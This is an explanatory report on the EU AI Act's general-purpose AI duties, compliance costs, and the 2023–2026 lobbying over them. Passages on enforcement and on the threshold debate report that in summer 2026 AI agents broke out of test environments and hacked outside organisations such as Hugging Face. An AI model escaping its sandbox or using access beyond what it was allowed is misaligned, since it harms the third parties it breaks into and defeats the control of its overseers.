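# Does the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI regime hurt European AI competitiveness?

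## What do the rules ask of model makers, and what does compliance cost?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Since 2023 governments, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether the Act's duties on the makers of such models hold back European AI. In this dispute, competitiveness can mean how European model makers fare against rivals, how well other European firms can obtain and use AI, or where AI investment goes. The same rule can hurt competitiveness in one of these senses while helping it in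 another.

Much of the Act covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and medical devices. This classification depends on what a system is for, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act. The provider of a CV-screening tool must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, set up a quality management system and register the tool in an EU database. The GPAI rules apply to the underlying model, whatever anyone later builds on it. A start-up that makes a hiring tool on someone else's model may therefore have high-risk duties while the model's provider has the GPAI duties. If the start-up complains about "the AI Act", it probably means the high-risk part. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028 but, as the law firm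 Wilson Sonsini notes, did not change the enforcement date for GPAI providers.

### The duties

The European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended to July 2026, sets out four main duties for every GPAI provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting when rights holders have opted their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers.

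Providers of open-weight models have fewer obligations. They don't have to supply technical documentation or information for downstream companies if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify, since the Act requires that anyone may use, modify and distribute the model.

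The exemption disappears for a model with systemic risk, the most capable class. This upper tier came out of the 2023 negotiations, in which France, Germany and Italy had pushed for self-regulation. The Commission gives as examples of systemic risk that a model could enable chemical or biological attacks or large cyberattacks, or escape human control. Houthoff's *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists what the provider owes on top of the basic duties:

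- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and national authorities
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria, or of the provider expecting it to. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the notice can be due before training has finished, because a company plans its computing budget in advance and so should know whether the model will meet the criteria.

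The Act leaves open how a provider should carry out most of this, so the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and the AI Office published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation. The copyright chapter turns the copyright policy into specific commitments, such as ensuring that a signatory's web crawlers obey machine-readable instructions not to crawl a website. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Its signatories write a framework for managing risks and report to the AI Office on each model. The European Commission notes in a separate Q&A that this chapter also covers a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in AI agents.

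Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses case by case, so signing gives signatories some legal certainty.

### Where the compute line falls

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

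Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

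Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The formula counts only those active parameters, so a model with a very large total parameter count can still fall below the threshold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes a second method, based on the hardware, and discusses how hard compute is to estimate for complex architectures without a standard methodology.

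It is not publicly established which European models now exceed 10^25, because the estimate requires a token count, which developers often keep private. No European model seems to have exceeded it as of December 2023. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, counted two companies above 10^25 at the time, OpenAI and (to be confirmed) Inflection, and listed only American and Chinese names between 10^24 and 10^25. The French company Mistral is the most likely European candidate since then, but no confirmed compute figure for its largest models seems to be available.

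A model above the threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced. Its provider can ask the Commission to accept that it is not, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold or move the threshold. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that the criterion raises compliance costs for many models that pass the threshold but are much smaller than the well-known ones, and that this hurts their competitiveness. The possibility of rebuttal only partly weakens this argument, since preparing a rebuttal is itself legal work and the provider cannot know the outcome in advance.

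### The maximum fine

The fine for a GPAI provider can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that the fixed sum governs, and it weighs more the smaller the firm is:

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €300 million | €15 million | 5% |
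| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The Act softens some fines for small firms, but not those for GPAI providers. When a national authority fines a small or medium-sized enterprise, for example over a high-risk system, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended comparable treatment to small mid-cap companies for some of these fines. Under that rule, the firm with €20 million in turnover would risk €600,000. *Article 101*, which governs GPAI fines, contains no such clause in the European Commission's text of July 2026. A small GPAI provider has to rely on softer protections. The Commission must respect proportionality and take commitments under the Code into account, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. A fine of three quarters of turnover seems very unlikely to survive these checks, but a cautious investor will still see the ceiling first.

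The Omnibus also extended to small mid-caps several other simplifications previously limited to smaller firms, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission expected an extra 8,250 companies to benefit. The best-known simplification, which reduces technical documentation, is part of the high-risk rules and doesn't help companies in their role as model makers.

### What compliance costs

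The Future Society's memo appears to be the only published estimate of compliance costs for GPAI models that includes its calculations. Most figures in the debate concern high-risk systems. The memo compares the extra cost per model with the total investment needed to build it. The compliance costs in euros below are sums of the memo's component costs.

| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
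|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The cost has three parts. For internal evaluations, the memo assumes five extra full-time staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, which comes to €362,500 at 10^24 FLOP. It assumes the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. External evaluations cost about €101,000 at 10^24 and €410,000 at 10^26, allowing for a second attempt if the first fails. Documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000, a figure that relies on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for high-risk systems. The memo draws on interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluators, and calls its calculations back-of-the-envelope.

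The compliance share depends heavily on the budget it is measured against. The memo's budget includes the purchase of all the chips and €41 million for a year of labour, a figure derived from OpenAI's staff costs and used at every scale. A European firm that rents its chips and employs far fewer people has a much smaller budget, so the same compliance cost takes up a larger share of it. An older answer by the European Commission put the cost of training at the 10^25 level in the tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, the same compliance bill would be about 3.3% of that, roughly eight times the share in the table.

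The estimate also depends on which version of the law the memo priced. It used Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the text then under negotiation and covered every foundation model, including open-source ones. The final Act has no quality management duty for GPAI providers and requires evaluations only for models above the systemic-risk threshold. The memo treats its figures as an upper bound, which is fair for a small provider. This is less clear for a provider of a systemic-risk model, because the calculation leaves out incident reporting, securing the infrastructure and the legal work of dealing with a regulator. The Future Society was also advocating stricter rules, and used the result to argue that they would not hinder innovation. The estimate is still useful because it suggests that compliance costs very roughly a million euros per model, rather than tens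 of millions.

A fixed compliance cost of €1 million is 0.2% of a €500 million training budget but 10% of a €10 million one. Regulation often raises this concern for small firms, but the two tiers reduce it, since a company with €10 million to spend will often stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and not have to run evaluations. It would still need the documentation on the memo's list, estimated at €20,000 to €30,000 in the 2021 assessment, plus a copyright policy and a training summary, whose costs the memo does not include. The burden is heaviest, relative to its means, for a firm with modest revenue that has just crossed the threshold, a description that fits a European challenger better than OpenAI or Google.

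### How such rules could hurt or help

The main burden of compliance may be delay rather than expense. In the memo, internal evaluations take four months for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If they run alongside training, the cost is staff salaries. If they start only when the model is finished, the launch also slips by four months, and the memo does not price that delay. A provider unsure how the Commission will interpret a duty may also hold a model back from the EU. If that provider is foreign, European model makers lose nothing and might gain customers, but European firms that wanted to build on the model are worse off.

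The rules plausibly have benefits too, mostly for downstream companies. Providers must give these companies at least the information listed in *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Without it, a small firm would have to test the model itself or trust the supplier, and it might still have high-risk duties to meet. Teichmann (2026) makes the related argument that duties should follow control, so that those who design and train a model bear the transparency and safety obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, companies that modify a model become GPAI providers only in exceptional cases, so tuning an existing model does not normally bring a provider's obligations.

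The Commission also argues that one set of rules, instead of differing national ones, opens a bigger market, and that buyers who trust AI will buy more of it. The single set of rules is a real advantage if the alternative was differing national laws, but less of one if the alternative was no law. The trust argument is a guess about buyers and needs evidence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The general-purpose AI duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the AI Office could not enforce the duties and instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market.

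The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, had found supervision very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered protection against model theft, access for external evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions, which suggests that a good part of the industry was still failing to meet one of the cheaper duties a year after it took effect.

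The harder cases concern safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that models could be restricted or recalled in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had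 changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the same paragraph, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". An agent that escapes from a sandbox onto the internet is arguably in real-world conditions, even if nobody intended to test it there. This matters for European developers too, since a broad reading would apply the GPAI rules to their laboratory work before they have a product to sell.

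As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines or formal proceedings against any GPAI provider. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

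## Why did France, Germany and Italy resist binding rules in 2023?

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Council, where national governments negotiate, added duties in 2022 for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses. France held the Council presidency at the time. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament went further and adopted Article 28b on "foundation models", the usual term for general-purpose models in that year's debate (Taylor Wessing, 2023).

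Article 28b covered every foundation model, whatever its risk category. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to write extensive technical documentation and have their models evaluated, for example with independent experts. Makers of generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data.

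### The companies' letter

Executives from about 150 European companies objected within weeks in an open letter, which Fortune (2023) reported on 30 June. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified the initiators in its investigation *Byte by byte* as the Airbus chairman René Obermann, the venture investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Most signatories of the letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came from firms that would use AI rather than build models, such as Siemens, Renault and Carrefour. The signatories included the three founders of Mistral but nobody from Aleph Alpha, the leading German model maker.

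The signatories expected "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". They warned that innovative companies would move abroad and that investors would pull out of European foundation models, but gave no figures for either. They still wrote that the law must enforce safety testing before release and a duty of care in development. They wanted it to state broad principles and leave the detail to an expert EU body that could adapt quickly. The EU ended up with a fairly similar arrangement, an AI Office and a Code of Practice.

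### The non-paper

By late October 2023 Parliament had given up on identical rules for all models. The Spanish presidency's draft of 5 November would have required ordinary providers to supply documentation and proof of copyright compliance. It would have required risk assessments and audits only for the most powerful models, most of which were American. Four days later, in a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

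France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative on 18 November 2023 in a non-paper (an informal position document) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in how people apply it. Their proposal would place legal duties on general-purpose systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but not on the models underneath.

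France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general-purpose models, following principles the G7 countries had agreed. Developers would have to make a model card available for each model, describing how it works, what it can do and where its limits are. The card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

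An AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly left breaches uncorrected during an observation period, the EU could set up a sanctions system after an impact assessment. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) saw only a declaration of lofty principles in the proposal and asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. That is a fair question about the first years, but the proposal was not quite that empty, since it allowed for sanctions later.

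The governments also rejected a two-tier approach, even though the upper tier would have burdened mainly their companies' American rivals. According to The Decoder, they feared that if a code bound only the big providers, customers would trust the smaller European ones less. Here the governments treated following rules as a selling point, which is in tension with the claim that rules put European firms at a disadvantage.

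### Mistral and Cédric O

Other companies were arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself before Mistral started in April 2023. Microsoft had asked the Commission in March to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, and OpenAI had made the same case before it released ChatGPT. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave the argument its best-known form in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch wrote that people can use the programming language C to write malware, but the law bans malware rather than regulating C. On 17 November, the day before the non-paper, President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event that the Act should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive'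 AI regulation*, 2023).

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. Macron hosted Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, for dinner at the Elysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the next week saw the head of state announce a policy based on it.

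The campaigners describe Cédric O as Mistral's main lobbyist. He was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, and that year he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if it made European and American law diverge. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. In 2023 he wrote that the foundation model rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his shares earned him €23 million.

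The French ethics authority's opinion, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), barred O from taking stakes in companies he had supervised, contracted with or taken decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. This is narrower than the campaigners' claim that the authority had forbidden him to own shares in tech companies. Mistral did not exist while he was in office, so the actual ban would not obviously have covered it. The opinion's limits on lobbying are more relevant to 2023. Until May 2025 O could not approach the economy, finance or digital ministries, and for three years he could not approach ministers who had served alongside him. The opinion does not mention the president. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the authority had confirmed opening a file on O, but no outcome seems to be public.

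O answered under oath in May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). He said his positions had not changed at all. He had always supported rules on risky uses, and he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, including those that would bind his own new company, which makes AI products for children. He opposed regulating a technology by its power, an idea he said had entered the talks in September 2023. That date seems inconsistent with the letter he helped to initiate in June of that year, which already attacked the rules on foundation models. The rest of his account is plausible, since the Act he dealt with as a minister mostly regulated uses.

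In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had negotiated the deal while lobbying for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not show that it had. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, and Microsoft's investment was small compared with the €385 million Mistral had raised in December (Bergen, 2024, *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*). But the deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent of American technology companies.

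### Aleph Alpha and the German government

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary of findings by the campaign group LobbyControl. The officials included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August, the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat, where he met the whole government. The lobbying papers LobbyControl obtained called for regulating applications but not the models. Wissing told Reuters much the same in November, as quoted by DailyAI.

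Habeck was somewhat vaguer. After French, German and Italian officials met with industry in October, he called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". His ministry also had a political interest in the subject. An internal memo of April 2023 had recommended that the ministry become more visible in AI because of the heavy media coverage. In November, Habeck stood beside Andrulis to announce that Aleph Alpha had raised more than $500 million.

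Andrulis set out the company's case in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a written statement to the German parliament for a hearing in May 2023. He asked how a small firm could carry out the risk assessment in Article 28b, which would require it to have or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, and health and safety, at a cost nobody could predict. Many terms were undefined, he argued, and might remain so until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on them years later. He said the Act was already costing the company money because customers were raising the future rules in contract negotiations. American corporations, he added, could call for strict regulation because they had large legal teams.

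Andrulis also said that Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million, about a thousandth of OpenAI's capital. Every extra cost matters to a firm with so little money, but the funding gap opened before there were any rules that could have caused it.

### Who would bear the costs?

Parliament's negotiators wanted the duties in the law itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quoted Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the talks, as saying that leaving the matter to later implementing acts was "not the desired scenario". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quoted an unnamed parliament official who called the non-paper "a declaration of war". A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that an Act that left out foundation models would be "a historic failure".

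The critics' main economic argument, which Bareis put most sharply, was that the three governments' proposal would move compliance and liability costs from model makers to thousands of downstream companies and public agencies. A small firm is responsible for bias in the hiring tool it sells, but it cannot inspect the underlying model's training data or retrain the model. Without duties on the model maker, each such firm has to find the same defects itself.

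In a hypothetical case, 500 firms build on a model and each spends €10,000 checking it for the same faults, for a total of €5 million. If the model's maker could find and document those faults once for €1 million, giving it that duty would be cheaper for European business as a whole, and most European AI companies build on other companies' models.

But the saving is smaller than this suggests. A downstream firm must still test its own product, because a model that is sound in general can still be biased when it ranks job applicants. The model's maker may also pass on its costs through higher prices. Bareis goes too far in saying that all the costs would shift, because the three governments proposed model cards, which would have given downstream firms some of the information they needed. But for at least some years, the firms would have had no way to make a supplier produce an honest card.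 Andrulis himself had told the German parliament that companies using AI in high-risk areas need transparency about the provider's methods.

The case for regulating only uses is strongest for harms such as unfair hiring, which depend on what someone does with a model. It is weaker when the danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access to it. If a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack, there is no downstream company for the law to regulate. In the incidents of summer 2026, the models broke into outside systems during the developers' own tests, before anyone had built a product on them. Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages also fails here, because a model can write the malware itself.

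The complaint about costs was a good argument against Article 28b, which imposed the same obligations on a start-up as on Google. The complaint was much weaker by November, because the Spanish draft would probably have exempted firms of Aleph Alpha's size from the risk assessments that Andrulis had objected to. The three governments also opposed that draft.

### The December compromise

The Commission had circulated a compromise on 19 November, with model cards for all providers, extra duties for models with systemic risk and codes of practice to fill in the detail. Parliament and the governments reached agreement on 8 December. DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the talks took almost 40 hours.

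| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding duties | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding duties with fines, plus a voluntary code |
| Documentation | All models | Model card for all models | All models, with relief for open-weight ones |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training data | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and training summary |
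| Risk assessment | All models | Red-teaming results on the model card | Only models with systemic risk |

France, Germany and Italy thus failed to prevent the two tiers or binding law, but they gained lighter duties for most models and a large role for a code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the outcome a major victory for Big Tech and credits the three governments' resistance. Their resistance can explain only part of the outcome, because Parliament had already conceded the tiers in October, before the non-paper.

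Macron was still unhappy. "I think it's not a good idea," he said in Toulouse on 11 December, warning that Europe would end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, 2023). The companies he was defending sounded less worried. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", though he did not want it to force him to disclose business secrets. O said in 2026 that the rules on powerful models were a problem only for small newcomers, not for a company with Mistral's funds. He could not recall which article caused the problem, and he said developers above the compute threshold must seek authorisation, whereas the Act requires a notification.

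Aleph Alpha (2023) said on 12 December, before the text was available, that it "moderately welcomes" the deal. It expected the changes to prevent overregulation in some areas, but warned that undefined legal terms would create uncertainty, which must not come at the expense of smaller providers. Andrulis later called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", while predicting that compliance costs would hurt (MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*). The campaigners read such verdicts as proof that the lobbying had worked. The verdicts also suggest that both companies could accept the two-tier structure the governments had fought.

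### What became of Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the leading models less than a year later. In August 2024 it centred its business on PhariaAI, software that lets companies and public bodies use AI models from any supplier. It would still develop language models but no longer try to outperform OpenAI or Meta. "The world changed," Andrulis told Bergen. He said a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment, and pointed to the industry's consolidation and the cost of computing power.

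People close to the company gave Bergen other reasons, including slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. Andrulis had focused on German customers despite an internal push to expand abroad. The company had forecast €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but made just under €1 million. Its funding round also contained less investment than the headline implied: €110 million was equity, €300 million was a ten-year research grant, and the rest was revenue guarantees.

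Bergen's report does not list regulation among the reasons. The GPAI duties were still a year away, but that alone doesn't rule them out as a cause, given what Andrulis had said in 2023 about customers anticipating the rules. Ludwig Ensthaler, an early investor, saw regulation as an advantage because German businesses have particular privacy and compliance requirements, which he thought Aleph Alpha was "best positioned" to meet.

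In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian company Cohere announced a plan to merge, with €500 million in financing from the German retail conglomerate Schwarz Group (Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Aleph Alpha had ousted its founder, Andrulis, shortly before. The German government backed the deal and plans to be an anchor customer. The two companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval (Potter's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

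Aleph Alpha still makes models. It released a new one, Kolibri, for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's October agency report *Aleph Alpha* (2026). If Kolibri counts as a general-purpose model, the company now has the basic GPAI duties.

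## Who has sought to pause or loosen the rules since 2024, and what changed?

### Draghi's report and speech

In September 2024, about a month after the AI Act entered into force, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi delivered *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report on the EU's economic weaknesses that the Commission had requested. Critics of the Act soon cited it, although it contains little about general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Draghi complained that the EU had around 100 technology laws, many of which dictated business practices in advance to avert possible risks. His example was the GPAI rules, which put extra requirements on models above a compute threshold that "some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He offered no evidence that the threshold had hurt anyone, and there could hardly have been any yet, because the GPAI duties would not apply for another eleven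 months.

The example also fits Draghi's argument badly. He wrote that the burden of EU regulation means only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply. But the threshold puts the heaviest duties on companies that can afford an enormous training run. Draghi also recommended excluding small and medium-sized firms from rules that only large companies can follow. The Act's two tiers roughly follow that idea, although they sort by computing power rather than company size.

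Draghi also complained that limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and stop European companies from assembling large data sets to train AI. He proposed to simplify the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), make national authorities apply it in the same way, and remove its overlaps with the AI Act. He did not mention high-risk systems in either complaint.

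In *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), the American think tank ITIF used Draghi's report to argue for much more than he had proposed. It thought the best option was to rescind the Act and write narrow rules for each sector. Since that was politically impossible, it asked for significant amendments, starting with fewer overlapping laws.

Draghi was more specific a year later. In Brussels on 16 September 2025, he called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty" but seemed fairly content with its GPAI rules (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He said the codes of practice that most major developers had signed, together with the Commission's guidelines, "have clarified responsibilities". He wanted to pause the next stage, the high-risk rules for areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks".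 His strongest demand was for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, which he said had made data about 20% more expensive for EU firms than for American ones.

Some coverage blurred these distinctions. Euronews (2025) began its story by saying that Draghi wanted to pause "the EU rules on AI". Bertuzzi's (2025) headline, *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*, was just as broad, though the article specified the high-risk rules.

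One of Draghi's remarks does concern model makers. He said enforcement should rest on assessment after the fact, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". Two months later, CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, made a related criticism, arguing that identifying models by a single compute threshold departed from the technological neutrality of the original, use-based Act.

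Capability is in principle a better measure than training compute, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. But a regulator can only measure a model's capabilities once it exists, whereas a company knows its planned compute in advance. Waiting for demonstrated risks can also mean waiting until harm occurs, as it did in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

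### Stop the clock

Before Draghi's speech, German politicians already wanted to revise the Act. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025) describes a leaked memo showing that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats discussed making it more "innovation-friendly" during coalition talks in March 2025. Several founders supported them. Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL found their openness to changing the Act encouraging. Daniel Khachab of Choco said that the Act "has to go". Choco makes ordering software for restaurants and their suppliers, so his objection probably concerns the rules on AI systems more than those on models. The German AI Association and the investor General Catalyst had estimated that compliance could cost a start-up €200,000 a year, but that figure covers AI compliance in general.

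Jonas Andrulis, then head of Aleph Alpha, was more cautious. He liked the idea of less "friction and complexity" but worried that a revision "might take a while and introduce new regulatory uncertainty". The worry proved reasonable, as the EU finished changing the law in June 2026, about five weeks before the main high-risk rules would have applied. Until a provisional deal in May, companies could not be sure whether to prepare for the old deadline or count on a new one.

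Poland suggested a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic asked for one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. That month, the Commission said it was open to a pause if compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

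On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 European companies and investors, sent the Commission an open letter asking it to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) reported that 44 business leaders signed, while Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* reported 49. Most ran companies that use AI, such as Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Carrefour. Two model makers, Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs, also joined, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025).

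The pause would have covered the GPAI duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. The signatories wanted it to last until practical standards and guidance existed, according to Silicon Canals. They argued that complex rules endangered both "the development of European champions" and the ability of other industries to use AI at scale, as quoted in The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The GPAI duties could directly cause only the first of these harms, since most firms in those other industries do not make models.

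The complaint about missing guidance was fair. The Code of Practice was two months late, and the duties it was supposed to explain would apply to model makers in less than a month. But the Commission published the Code a week after the letter, which removed much of the case for pausing the GPAI rules. The technical standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

The Commission ruled out any pause or grace period, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and the GPAI duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them for another year, which softened the effect on providers. If the Commission had granted a two-year pause, the duties would have begun only in August 2027, and the AI Office could not have enforced them when the hacking incidents happened in the summer of 2026.

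### Who signed the Code

Mistral signed the Code of Practice within weeks of asking for the pause. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, listed it on 29 July among the companies that had signed, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft followed. By early August 2025 the best-known model makers had divided like this:

| Company | Chapters signed |
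|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral | All three |
| Aleph Alpha | Transparency and copyright |
| xAI | Safety and security |
| Meta | None |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and objected to anything that departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts, especially those on copyright, harmful to innovation. Anthropic was the most positive of the American labs and said the Code matched principles it already supported.

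The American labs were divided over the rules, and some were more concerned about copyright and disclosure than about safety testing, even though the safety chapter requires the most work. A likely reason is that the large labs already ran their own safety evaluations, whereas having to explain where their training data came from could expose them to lawsuits.

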